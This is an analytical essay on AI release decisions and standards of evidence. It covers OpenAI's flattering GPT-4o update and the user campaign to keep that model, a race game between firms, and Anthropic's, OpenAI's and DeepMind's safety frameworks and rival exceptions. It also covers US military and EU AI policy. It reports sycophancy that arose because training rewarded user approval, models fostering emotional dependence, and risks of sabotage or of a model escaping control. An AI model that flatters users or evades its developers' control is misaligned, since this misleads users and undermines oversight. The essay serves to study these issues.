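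In the last stage of training, the model writes answers, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believes that this signal, together with other changes, weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. Sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the question and rates the answer, according to Interconnects (2025), a newsletter on AI research.

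OpenAI then checked the update in four ways. Automated tests covered personality and skills such as math and coding, and the results generally looked good. Safety evaluations could block a launch, but they dealt mostly with malicious users rather than harm the model might do to well-meaning ones. Experienced staff talked to the model, and some said its behavior felt "slightly off". Finally, in an A/B test, OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users and compared their reactions with everyone else's. Those users seemed to like it. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although its staff had been discussing the risk for a while.

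The company had to decide whether to hold back an update with good numbers because a few expert testers felt uneasy about it. It went ahead "due to the positive signals from the users who tried out the model". The burden of proof had fallen on the uneasy testers, whose only evidence was their impression.

The decision had some justification, since expert impressions are vague and a company that shelved every update some tester disliked would release very little. But the A/B test was badly suited to catching this flaw. The update had been trained partly on thumbs-up ratings, and the test counted those ratings among its measures of success, so a model trained to please users would score well on it. In drug-trial terms, user approval was a surrogate endpoint for benefit, and the training had increased approval without increasing the benefit to users.

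By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI saw that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. Even if adults may choose a more flattering model for themselves, these users had not chosen one, because nobody had told them about the change.

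OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B tests look good. It began adding sycophancy tests to its release process, planned an early testing phase for volunteers, and said it would announce even small updates along with their known limitations. In August, OpenAI wrote that it had changed how it uses feedback and was working to measure long-term usefulness, "not just whether you liked the answer in the moment". These promises raised the standard of evidence for a launch on paper, but they are weaker than a legal requirement because OpenAI also decides whether it has kept them.

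### Fast approval and slow harm

The April update failed so obviously that OpenAI noticed within three days. Dependence on a chatbot would take much longer to detect. Suppose an update makes 95 of every 100 users slightly happier and leads the other five to withdraw from their friends over the next six months. In a week-long A/B test, all 100 look satisfied. The five may look like the biggest successes, because they use the chatbot most.

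Once the company releases the update to everybody, it has no group of users without the update for comparison. If some heavy users are lonely six months later, it will be hard to tell whether the chatbot made them lonely or lonely people were drawn to it. Sarepta's eteplirsen trial lost its controlled comparison in the same way.

Ratings and usage figures have a large advantage over evidence of harm because they arrive within days, they come as precise numbers, and the company collects them anyway. But heavy use counts in a product's favor whether people keep using it because it helps or because they find it hard to stop. Bradley Karlin of ARPA-H, a federal health research agency, told the FDA's committee that health insurers worry about generative AI tools that promote engagement without clinical value.

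A developer can reply that no laboratory test will catch everything and that real use reveals problems. The April episode partly supports this, because monitoring after the release caught what the tests had missed. But relying on real use depends on harm appearing quickly and on the company being able to reverse its decision. Reversing a release became harder once some users had grown attached to GPT-4o.

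### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

On August 7, 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT without a transition period, according to Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about AI. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o. The next day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, posted that subscribers to the $20-a-month Plus plan could keep using GPT-4o while the company watched how many did (quoted in Willison, 2025). The following week OpenAI put GPT-4o back on the standard menu for all paying users, and Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users*.

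*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examined 1,482 English-language posts from the first nine days of the protest. About 27 percent expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13 percent described relying on it, mostly for work. One user with a creative business called the sudden removal "a huge blow". Some users also objected to having the change imposed on them. Among the 31 posts that used words like "forced", about half made claims about users' rights, compared with 15 percent of posts with little or no such language.

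Attachment varied by language. *The GPT-4o Shock* (Naito, 2025) found it in 78 percent of Japanese posts and 38 percent of English ones, in a sample of 150 from the first 48 hours. The largest study, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026), covers 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37 percent mentioned trust or a relationship with it, and 28 percent said no other model was an adequate replacement.

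All three samples consist of people who chose to post (381 accounts in Lai's and 6,270 in Wu's), so we can't use them to estimate how many ordinary users agreed. The posts are still good evidence that taking away a familiar model hurts people. But they give little support to the idea that users want the newest model as soon as possible, because the protesters wanted OpenAI to keep an old model and many of them disliked the new one.

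On January 29, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT 15 days later, on February 13. It said that only 0.1 percent of users still chose the model each day, and that newer models had the warmth and style settings people had asked for. That figure probably understates demand, because OpenAI had restored GPT-4o only for paying customers, so most users could not choose it. Some users began building their own versions (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*). In Wu's data, the protest peaked around the retirement, which went ahead on schedule.

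The campaign won within a day in August but lost in February, when its members were posting more than ever. OpenAI may have been better prepared the second time, with a replacement it trusted and fewer customers to lose. If so, the users' influence depended more on their value as customers than on the strength of their argument.

### Availability or safety

The campaign mostly changed which products were available, not what evidence OpenAI required before a release. The two overlap, though. Wu notes that OpenAI had listed a reduction in "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" among GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o. When OpenAI brought GPT-4o back, it gave users another six months with a model it considered worse in this respect.

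OpenAI also added a safeguard that many protesters resented. In September 2025, it confirmed that ChatGPT could switch models in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had picked. Of the posts in Wu's study that made a specific demand, about 21 percent opposed interventions of this general kind, including changes to safety mechanisms and restrictions on the model's behavior. That figure is rough because an AI model sorted the posts, and Wu has not yet tested how reliably it classified the demands. The most common demand, in 46 percent of those posts, was for OpenAI to explain its decisions and take responsibility for them, which is compatible with requiring stronger safety evidence.

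OpenAI came closest to a concession on safety in the January announcement, when it said it was addressing "unnecessary refusals and overly cautious or preachy responses". It was responding to complaints from users in general, and the change concerned how models should behave rather than which tests they must pass before release. Removing a pointless refusal does not make a model less safe, although users and safety staff will not always agree on which refusals are pointless.

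No user campaign described here persuaded OpenAI to require less safety evidence. The one clear change to its requirements, after the April update, was to require more, and user feedback was among the signals that had alerted the company. Users had influenced the decision to launch that update without campaigning for it, because their favorable reactions outweighed the doubts of expert testers.

The protests could still affect later safety decisions. Naito argues that once users are attached to a model, changing it for safety reasons becomes commercially and politically harder, so developers should act before the attachment forms. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a clinical comparison of successive GPT models, cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its removal. Most drugs do not make patients attached to the drug itself, though addictive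 ones can have a similar effect. A user's testimony that a chatbot is indispensable is therefore not enough to show whether the user is benefiting greatly or showing a symptom of harm.

### Users and the wider public

AI users who want faster releases are at odds with most of the public, whereas patients who campaign for a drug rarely face organized opposition. In an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 American adults in September 2026, 64 percent said that AI was developing too quickly and 8 percent said too slowly (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). Majorities of both Democrats (76 percent) and Republicans (54 percent) chose "too quickly". *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports a similar split in February, 63 percent to 2 percent.

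In *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), about eight in ten adults called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while about half said the same of promoting innovation.

Even heavy users were more negative than positive about AI, by 34 percent to 23 percent, in Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI W38 Topline* (2026). Someone can consistently use a chatbot every day and wish the whole field would slow down, because giving up the chatbot would deprive them of its help without slowing the field. High usage is therefore a poor guide to whether people approve of the pace.

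The polls also have limits. The questions were about AI in general, not about whether a company should hold back a particular model until it has run more tests, and respondents gave up nothing by answering "too fast". Some of the 64 percent might feel differently if a slowdown meant losing a tool they use at work. And a majority can be wrong about whether a given model is dangerous.

Patient groups, many of them with industry money, had to hire staff and travel to hearings to argue for access to drugs. Satisfied ChatGPT users can show developers their support by pressing a thumbs-up button or just by returning the next day. These ratings and usage figures mostly don't measure how many people think AI is moving too fast, and many of those people use the product and so count in its favor.

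## The case from commercial rivalry

A user who cannot get a new model from one company can often get a similar one from another. AI developers argue that a careful company achieves little by waiting alone, because the public will get the dangerous capability anyway from a less careful one. They also argue that the careful company loses customers, revenue and eventually the means to train leading models. It then has weaker models to study and less influence over governments and the rest of the industry.

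Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, put this argument at the front of version 3.0 of its frontier safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in February 2026. If one developer paused to build safeguards while others carried on without them, Anthropic wrote, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It argued that responsible developers would lose their ability to do safety research, and the world could end up less safe. Anthropic conceded that this had not happened yet, but thought it likely enough to plan for.

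Patients and users ask for access despite the risk. Anthropic argues that going ahead can be the safer choice. This conclusion is convenient for a company that wants to go ahead, but it may still be right.

### A race between two firms

A small game with invented numbers shows when the argument holds. Two firms are racing to release a powerful model, and each chooses between brief and full testing. The winner earns 100 and the loser earns nothing. If both make the same choice, each has a 50 percent chance of winning, but a firm that tests briefly against a rival that tests fully wins 80 percent of the time. The winning model has a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster if its maker tested briefly and a 2 percent chance if it tested fully. If a disaster happens, both firms lose D, whichever one caused it.

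When the firms choose differently, the hasty firm wins four times in five, so the disaster risk is 8.4 percent (0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2). A firm's expected result is its chance of winning times 100, minus the disaster risk times D.

| Firm's testing | Rival's testing | Chance of winning | Disaster risk | Result at D = 100 | Result at D = 1,000 | Result at D = 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | Brief | 50% | 10% | 40 | −50 | −150 |
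| Full | Brief | 20% | 8.4% | 11.6 | −64 | −148 |
| Brief | Full | 80% | 8.4% | 71.6 | −4 | −88 |
| Full | Full | 50% | 2% | 48 | 30 | 10 |

At D = 100, brief testing is the better choice whatever the rival does. A firm that tests briefly gets 40 instead of 11.6 if its rival also tests briefly, and 71.6 instead of 48 if its rival tests fully. Both firms therefore test briefly and get 40 each. They would get 48 each if both tested fully, but neither firm can bring that about alone.

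Full testing always lowers a firm's expected winnings by 30 points. Against a careful rival, it cuts the disaster risk from 8.4 to 2 percent, which is worthwhile if D exceeds about 469. Against a hasty rival, which will probably win anyway, it cuts the risk only from 10 to 8.4 percent, so D has to exceed 1,875. Between those values, each firm does best by matching the other, so both will test fully if they trust each other to do so and rush otherwise. Above 1,875, full testing is better whatever the rival does, and the firms need no agreement.

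D counts only the firms' own losses. A disaster that killed thousands of strangers might hurt a company much less than it hurt the world, so D could be 100 even when the total harm is far larger. The result also depends heavily on how much speed matters. If brief testing raised a firm's chance of winning to only 55 percent, full testing would be best against any rival once D passed about 139. Someone can accept the reasoning about the race and still doubt that a few more weeks of testing would lose it.

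*Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models a more general race in which any number of teams with different levels of skill choose how much safety to give up for speed. In this model, adding teams can increase the danger, and so can enmity, meaning how much a team minds losing to a rival that builds its AI safely. The danger is greater when cutting corners matters more than skill. Enmity has the same effect in the two-firm game. If the loser earned 50 instead of nothing, the thresholds of 469 and 1,875 would halve, and the firms would become careful at lower stakes.

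In their most surprising result, teams take more risks when they know more about one another's capabilities. AI companies know a lot about their rivals' capabilities because companies publish test scores to advertise their models. But in the middle range of the two-firm game, knowledge of a rival's caution allows both firms to test fully.

In the game, a firm that tests fully against a hasty rival still reduces the risk slightly, from 10 to 8.4 percent, whereas Anthropic argues that one firm pausing alone could increase it. For that to be true, the careful firm's presence among the leaders must make its rivals safer. If losing that influence raised the disaster risk of the hasty firm's model above 12 percent, the careful firm would increase the overall risk by testing fully, because it would usually lose to the hasty firm.

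A leading company has some influence of this kind, though nobody has measured how much. Anthropic (2026), in a post explaining the new policy, points out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first policy. California, New York and the European Union later began requiring such documents. But Anthropic gained this influence by promising to do more than its rivals, so it may lose that influence if it promises less.

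### How Anthropic's exception became the rule

Anthropic's first policy, published in September 2023, matched each level of capability with a set of required safeguards. The company committed to pausing if it could not put those safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund of the AI governance research organization GovAI, traces what happened to the exceptions.

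In 2023, Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a clearly bad actor was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent and AI could help to prevent it. Few ordinary competitors would fit that description.

The second version, from October 2024, had a much broader exception. It applied if another developer had passed, or was "on track to imminently pass", one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. It no longer required the rival to be malicious or a catastrophe to be close. Anthropic said it might then lower its own safeguards, and would invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

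With version 3.0, on February 24, 2026, Anthropic removed most of the rule that the exception had applied to. It dropped its commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable, and the promise to pause that this implied. The policy now separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic still promises to maintain its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons. Tougher measures, such as security strong enough to stop a hostile state from stealing a model, are now recommendations for the whole industry. According to Semafor, one executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

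Under the earlier versions, Anthropic had to meet the strict standard unless it had evidence of a reckless rival. Now it only has to meet the weaker standard, unless it has evidence that its rivals are careful or far behind. Companies rarely have good evidence about one another's safeguards, so the weaker standard is likely to apply in most cases.

Besides rivalry, Anthropic cited the limits of its tests, which could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests could not show that the risk was high either. Laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models were available by the time the studies finished. The company added that the US government had shown little interest in safety rules, and that one developer might be unable to meet the highest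 standards alone. The research institute RAND has described the security needed to stop the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

Impossible requirements are a good reason to rewrite a policy, but ambiguous tests are a weaker one, because Anthropic already dealt with them by adding the safeguards whenever it could not tell whether they were needed.

The rewrite also lowered the standard of evidence directly. Under the old policy, if a model could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, the company had to write an "affirmative case" identifying the main risks of the model pursuing its own goals and explaining how it had reduced them. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced on its policy page that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but admitted that ruling it out with confidence was becoming harder and more subjective. As a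 precaution, it published a report on the model's sabotage risks. Two weeks later, it replaced the threshold with a much higher one and presented the strong safety argument that goes with the new threshold as a recommendation to the industry.

### What Anthropic still promises

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on July 8, 2026. Its Appendix A covers three competitive situations:

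- **Anthropic is ahead.** If Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and clear evidence that no competitor soon will, it will delay development and release until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This promise lapses when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- **Every competitor is careful.** If Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make a strong argument of that kind, it will match or exceed their overall protection. It will delay until it can.
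- **One competitor has a better safeguard.** If Anthropic could adopt the safeguard at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything.

A model counts as highly capable only if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI-driven research has roughly doubled the pace of AI progress. Both promises to delay therefore apply only once AI is very advanced.

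The promise to match careful competitors is the strategy that works in the middle range of the two-firm game. A rival that wants to be cautious can read it and worry less that Anthropic will take advantage. But a single competitor that is careless, or whose practices Anthropic cannot observe, cancels the promise. Appendix A contains no promise to delay if some firms are careful and others are not, which seems the most likely kind of market. In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate. That freedom matters, but competitors and the public can't rely on it as they could on a commitment.

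In a mixed market, Anthropic can defend going ahead by pointing to marginal risk, the risk a new model adds to what already exists, including rivals' models, as opposed to its total risk. The policy attaches conditions to this defense. If Anthropic judges the industry's total risk to be high and relies partly on marginal risk, it must also explain:

- how its models and safeguards compare with competitors';
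- how that comparison affected its decision;
- what benefits it expects from continuing;
- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

If the argument plays a major role, Anthropic's board must approve the assessment, and so must its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which the company created to help hold it to its public mission. Otherwise, the chief executive and the official responsible for the policy decide, then inform the board and the trust.

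Anthropic must give these explanations in Risk Reports, which it introduced with version 3.0 and must publish every three to six months. The reports cover all its publicly released models and any internal models that pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds. For each threat, Anthropic must assess the risk that remains after its safeguards and explain whether the benefits justify it. It has promised to admit when a model poses a significant total risk, even if the marginal risk is small.

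Outside review of these reports is mandatory only when a report covers a highly capable model and is too heavily redacted for an outside researcher to judge its conclusions properly, or when the Trust asks for a review. Anthropic gives reviewers the report within a week of sending it to the board and asks for comments within 30 days, so the comments may arrive after the decision. Anthropic can therefore rely on a marginal-risk argument that no independent reviewer has yet checked.

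### GovAI's criticisms and partial defense

Williams and Freund disliked Anthropic's new policy at first but viewed it more favorably after studying it. Their main objection is that Anthropic is more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks now that it has dropped its commitment to pause. Breaking that commitment would have damaged the company's reputation and might have prompted regulators to act, while keeping it would have shown the world that Anthropic took the danger seriously. They expect a pause to attract much more attention than a Risk Report in which Anthropic calls the danger unacceptable but still justifies deployment.

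They also think Anthropic let people believe the promise was firmer than it was, and that some of those people now have less reason to trust its new promises. Other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies, including commitments to halt development, without publishing anything like a Risk Report in return. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the AI evaluation organization METR, lists such commitments among the elements the policies shared.

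They also argue that if Anthropic is right that no company can act alone without falling behind its rivals, it should be pushing much harder for regulation that binds them all. It could also have made promises that were easy to keep and did not depend on rivals, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval for every model above a certain capability. Anthropic also still sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

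Williams and Freund defend the policy by comparing Anthropic's three options. Anthropic could have kept its promise and paused, but it believed it would then have fallen behind and lost its ability to do safety research. It could have kept the promise on paper and later used the exception for rivals, which would have rewarded it for claiming that its marginal risk was small. Or it could admit that it was unlikely to pause alone, explain why and offer more transparency. Williams and Freund prefer the honest admission. They were also less alarmed than other critics because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause and the promise had always had an exception.

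This defense is persuasive about the old policy, but a company that relies on marginal risk in a Risk Report has the same incentive to find that the risk is small. Approval by the board and the Trust is a check on that incentive, although the company's own staff write the assessment they see.

Williams and Freund stress that Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguard; the loosening concerned stronger measures for future models. They count the Risk Reports as a real gain, especially because the reports cover internal models. But the gain may be smaller than it looks, since they note that the reports appear broadly consistent with what California and the European Union now expect companies to give regulators.

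### Rivals in OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's policies

OpenAI wrote its own exception in April 2025, ten months before Anthropic's rewrite. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines a "High" capability as one that significantly increases an existing danger, such as by helping novices make known biological weapons, and a "Critical" capability as one that creates an unprecedented danger. OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before it releases a High model, and it must halt development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that would be sufficient.

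The exception applies when another company develops or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then lower its own requirements in that area, but only if it:

- rigorously confirms that this has happened;
- judges that the change will not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- publicly acknowledges the change;
- keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to back this up.

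OpenAI's announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), began its description of the exception by stating that the company "may adjust our requirements" in such a case. Fortune (2025) reported that this line drew criticism.

On paper, OpenAI's exception is narrower than Anthropic's current policy. The rival must already have developed or released the system, whereas Anthropic's 2024 version also covered a rival that was only on track to pass a threshold. OpenAI also keeps the strict standard as its default. But whenever its internal safety group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it also considers, among other factors, the "baseline risk from other deployments", meaning models that other companies have already released. The exception's conditions do not apply to this ordinary judgment, so a rival's carelessness could influence a decision without any public announcement.

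According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company still applied the 2025 framework on September 1, 2026, when it classified Astra as its first model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI has a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, for complying with California and European law. Under that document's rules for accepting risk, OpenAI does not deploy a model whose remaining risk is too high, and the rules do not mention rivals. The explicit exception for rivals is in the 2025 framework, which is voluntary and which OpenAI uses alongside the legal one.

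OpenAI has also shown that a leading company can slow down without waiting for the others. In August 2026, after a security incident and early signs of Astra's abilities, it stopped one kind of training for two weeks on the models it planned to release and kept its largest planned run on hold, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had a strong reason of its own to do so, since a model that breaks into other systems during training endangers its maker, which means D in the game was high. To pace the whole field, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for collective action among developers combined with government measures that change their incentives.

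Google DeepMind also made its policy conditional. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, it wrote that some safeguards would benefit society much less unless other developers used them too, and that its own adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. This wording is looser than OpenAI's, which lists conditions that must be met first. A year later, Semafor reported that the chief executives of Google DeepMind and Anthropic had both suggested that no single AI company could slow down without help from regulators.

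All three companies thus present themselves as the careful firm held back by less careful rivals. They can't all be right about one another, but each can sincerely believe it and then treat the others' releases as a reason to hurry.

### How the baseline slips

Marginal risk is a sensible measure for some decisions. If one company already sells a poorly guarded model that helps people make biological weapons, a second company protects few people by withholding an equally capable model, because a terrorist can use the first. This reasoning fails if the second model is more capable, or if the first company later fixes or withdraws its own.

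The case from commercial rivalry also fails when the danger comes from the model itself rather than its users. A second model that might escape its developer's control adds to the danger from the first instead of replacing it. If five companies each run an independent 2 percent risk of losing control of a model, the chance that at least one of them does is about 9.6 percent.

Even where the measure is sensible for a single release, it works less well over a series of releases, because each one becomes part of the baseline for the next. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the yearly risk of a catastrophe is 1 percent and every company releases a model only if it adds no more than one percentage point. The first release raises the risk to 2 percent. A rival compares its model with this new baseline, adds another point, and also complies. After ten such releases the risk is 11 percent,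 even though every company has followed the rule. A limit of 3 percent on the total risk would have stopped the process after two releases.

Drug researchers call a similar problem biocreep. When giving patients a placebo would be unethical, a company may test a new antibiotic against an existing one and show only that it is not worse by more than a set margin. If the margin is five percentage points and each new drug becomes the comparison for the next, the cure rate can fall from 90 percent to 70 percent in four steps. Researchers can prevent this by comparing every new drug with the best established one.

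AI developers have partly adopted the same remedy. In OpenAI's framework, the High threshold for biology compares the help a model gives with the help available from 2021 tools. Anthropic assesses whether a model can replace scarce weapons experts, using as its baseline a world with only the best AI models of 2023. A fixed baseline prevents a company from calling a model harmless merely because a competitor recently released something similar.

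These dates determine whether a model counts as dangerous, but not which safeguards the company must then apply, and both companies let rivals' behavior affect those safeguards. OpenAI's condition that a change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk doesn't solve this problem, because OpenAI would measure the increase against a baseline that already includes the rival's model. Anthropic's promise to report total risk would at least let readers see the baseline rise. But outside the situations in Appendix A, Anthropic has not named a level of total risk at which it would have to stop.

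## The case from national security and competitiveness

A company worried about careless competitors can ask its government to set rules for all of them, but a government worried about a rival state has no higher authority to ask. Officials who want to move fast on AI argue that their safety rules slow only their own side, and that losing the lead to a hostile state would itself be dangerous.

*America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, predicted that the country with the largest AI ecosystem would set global standards and "reap broad economic and military benefits". Six months earlier, Executive Order 14179 had made it US policy to "sustain and enhance" American dominance in AI.

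The military argument is clearest in hacking. A model that finds software flaws faster than people can repair them gives its owner a way into other countries' power grids, banks and weapons. It also lets defenders find the flaws first, so keeping it from them for three months leaves their systems exposed for that long. A lead in AI might also last, because AI models now do part of the work of building their successors, and a country that is slightly ahead could use its better models to pull further ahead. If it spent a few months on testing, it could lose that lead and never regain it.

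Suppose, with invented numbers, that three more months of testing would cut the chance of a disastrous failure from 2 percent to 1 percent, but raise the chance that a hostile state gains a lasting lead from 20 percent to 22 percent. If that lead would be half as bad as the disaster, the expected benefit and harm of the extra testing would be equal. If the delay raised the hostile state's chance by only half a percentage point, the benefit would be four times the harm. The result depends on how much a few months' delay would help the hostile state, and the action plan gives no estimate of that.

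The argument also supports building and using powerful AI more directly than it supports selling it. A public release earns money to develop the next model, but it may give the rival's hackers access to the current one.

### Speed in American policy

President Biden's 2023 order on AI required developers of the largest models to report their safety test results to the government. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. Since then, federal testing before release has depended mostly on cooperation between companies and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department. Anthropic and OpenAI have given the government early access to models since 2024, according to the James Madison Institute, a think tank that wants testing to stay voluntary. Voluntary tests can be as rigorous as compulsory ones, but a company can decline them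 or release the model before the testers finish.

The Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Defense Department, stated the trade-off most bluntly in its AI strategy, a memo of January 9, 2026. Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In AI research, alignment means that a system does what its makers and users intend. The memo doesn't define the word, and in a passage about slow deployment it could conceivably mean agreement between offices. The more natural reading is that it refers to the alignment of AI systems, which is how The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk*, a news report on a Navy strategy that repeats the trade-off, interprets it.

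Hegseth's memo requires the department to be able to deploy the newest models within 30 days of their public release, and buyers must treat this as a "primary procurement criterion". It lists testing and certification among the areas where officials must remove "blockers" to rapid use, and it creates a Barrier Removal Board that can waive requirements not set by statute. Leaders of the main projects must report every month on how fast they deploy, but the unclassified memo sets no comparable measure of failures or accidents.

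With only 30 days, the military will have to rely heavily on tests that the developer ran for other purposes. A model that is safe enough to help with an essay may be unsafe for planning an air strike. Hegseth's argument is strongest for office tasks, where people can easily catch mistakes, and weakest for weapons, because an unreliable weapon may offer no advantage. According to The Decoder, the department's generative AI platform had 1.5 million daily users in June 2026, up from 80,000 at its launch in December, and they used it for everything from routine office work to combat operations.

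The Department of Defense had already cut the staff of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which oversees trials of whether new weapons work in realistic conditions. The department's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) ordered the cuts in May 2025 on the grounds that some of the office's work was redundant and impeded rapid deployment. The order left the office with 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025).

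The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, later measured the effects in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). The testing office's authorized civilian positions fell from 89 to 30 within a month, then rose to 45 by January 2026. It oversaw 265 weapons programs in fiscal year 2024 and 173 in 2025, and the staff cuts were one of several reasons for that drop. GAO found that the reorganization had streamlined some processes, but that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programs.

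These figures cover all weapons, so they do not measure how well the department tests AI. They do show one way to weaken evidence without changing any test standard. The armed service that wants a weapon can still test it, but fewer independent people will notice if the test was poor.

### Europe's postponed rules

In the European Union, the argument has been mainly economic. The EU's AI Act imposes its most detailed duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, grades students or assists the police. In November 2025, before most of those duties applied, the European Commission proposed a package of changes to its digital laws. According to Morrison Foerster's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI*, the aim was to make European companies more competitive by cutting their administrative burden at least 25 percent by 2029, and 35 percent for small and medium-sized firms.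 *AI omnibus* (2026), from the industry association DIGITALEUROPE, went further and called for a pause because the standards and guidance that companies needed were missing.

The resulting law took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before the main high-risk duties would have begun. The law firm Cooley's summary, *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* (2026), gives the final dates.

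| Requirement | Old date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring software | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |
| Machine-readable labels on AI-generated content, for systems on the market before August 2, 2026 | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2026 |

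The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) justifies the delay by saying that late standards and late national preparations had made compliance more burdensome than expected. Some delay was reasonable, since a company can't easily show that its product meets an unfinished standard. The Commission had wanted the duties to begin only after it confirmed that the standards were ready. Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains. Companies can plan around a fixed date, but if the standards are late again, the same argument for postponement will apply.

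The delay will reduce protection for some products, although the lawmakers wrote that they did not intend this. Cooley notes that a company that lawfully sells a system before the deadline can keep selling the same model afterward without meeting the new duties, unless it significantly changes the design. A hiring tool that a private employer buys in mid-2027 may therefore never have to meet them.

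The EU delayed the act's rules for high-risk applications on competitiveness grounds, but not its rules for the most powerful models. The act's duties for general-purpose AI had applied since August 2025, and the EU gained the power to enforce them on schedule a year later. The new law also bans AI systems for making sexual images of real people without their consent, starting December 2, 2026.

### The June 2026 order

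In the United States, fear of attack began to increase support for government testing. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking abilities. The White House prepared an order on government testing and invited AI executives to the signing in late May, then abruptly postponed it, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026). The shelved draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a new model before the developer shared it with other partners. The signed version reduced that to 30 days, and some in the industry had wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

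The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which Trump signed on June 2, requires several agencies to develop a classified test of AI models' hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Under a voluntary framework, developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Officials and the developer choose those partners together so that, for example, operators of critical infrastructure can repair their systems before attackers get the model.

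This is a sensible answer to the worry that testing leaves defenders exposed, because the defenders get the model during the wait. But the order covers only hacking, and it expressly gives nobody the power to require a license. King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* reports that the White House denied on social media that it was overseeing AI models, because doing so would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation". Olaizola Rosenblat observes that the order rejected "an FDA for AI" while creating the kind of government benchmark that such a regulator would need.

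A classified test can include attack methods that would be dangerous to publish, and developers can't train their models to pass questions they have never seen. But secrecy also prevents outside researchers from judging whether the test's threshold makes sense or whether officials apply it equally to every company.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

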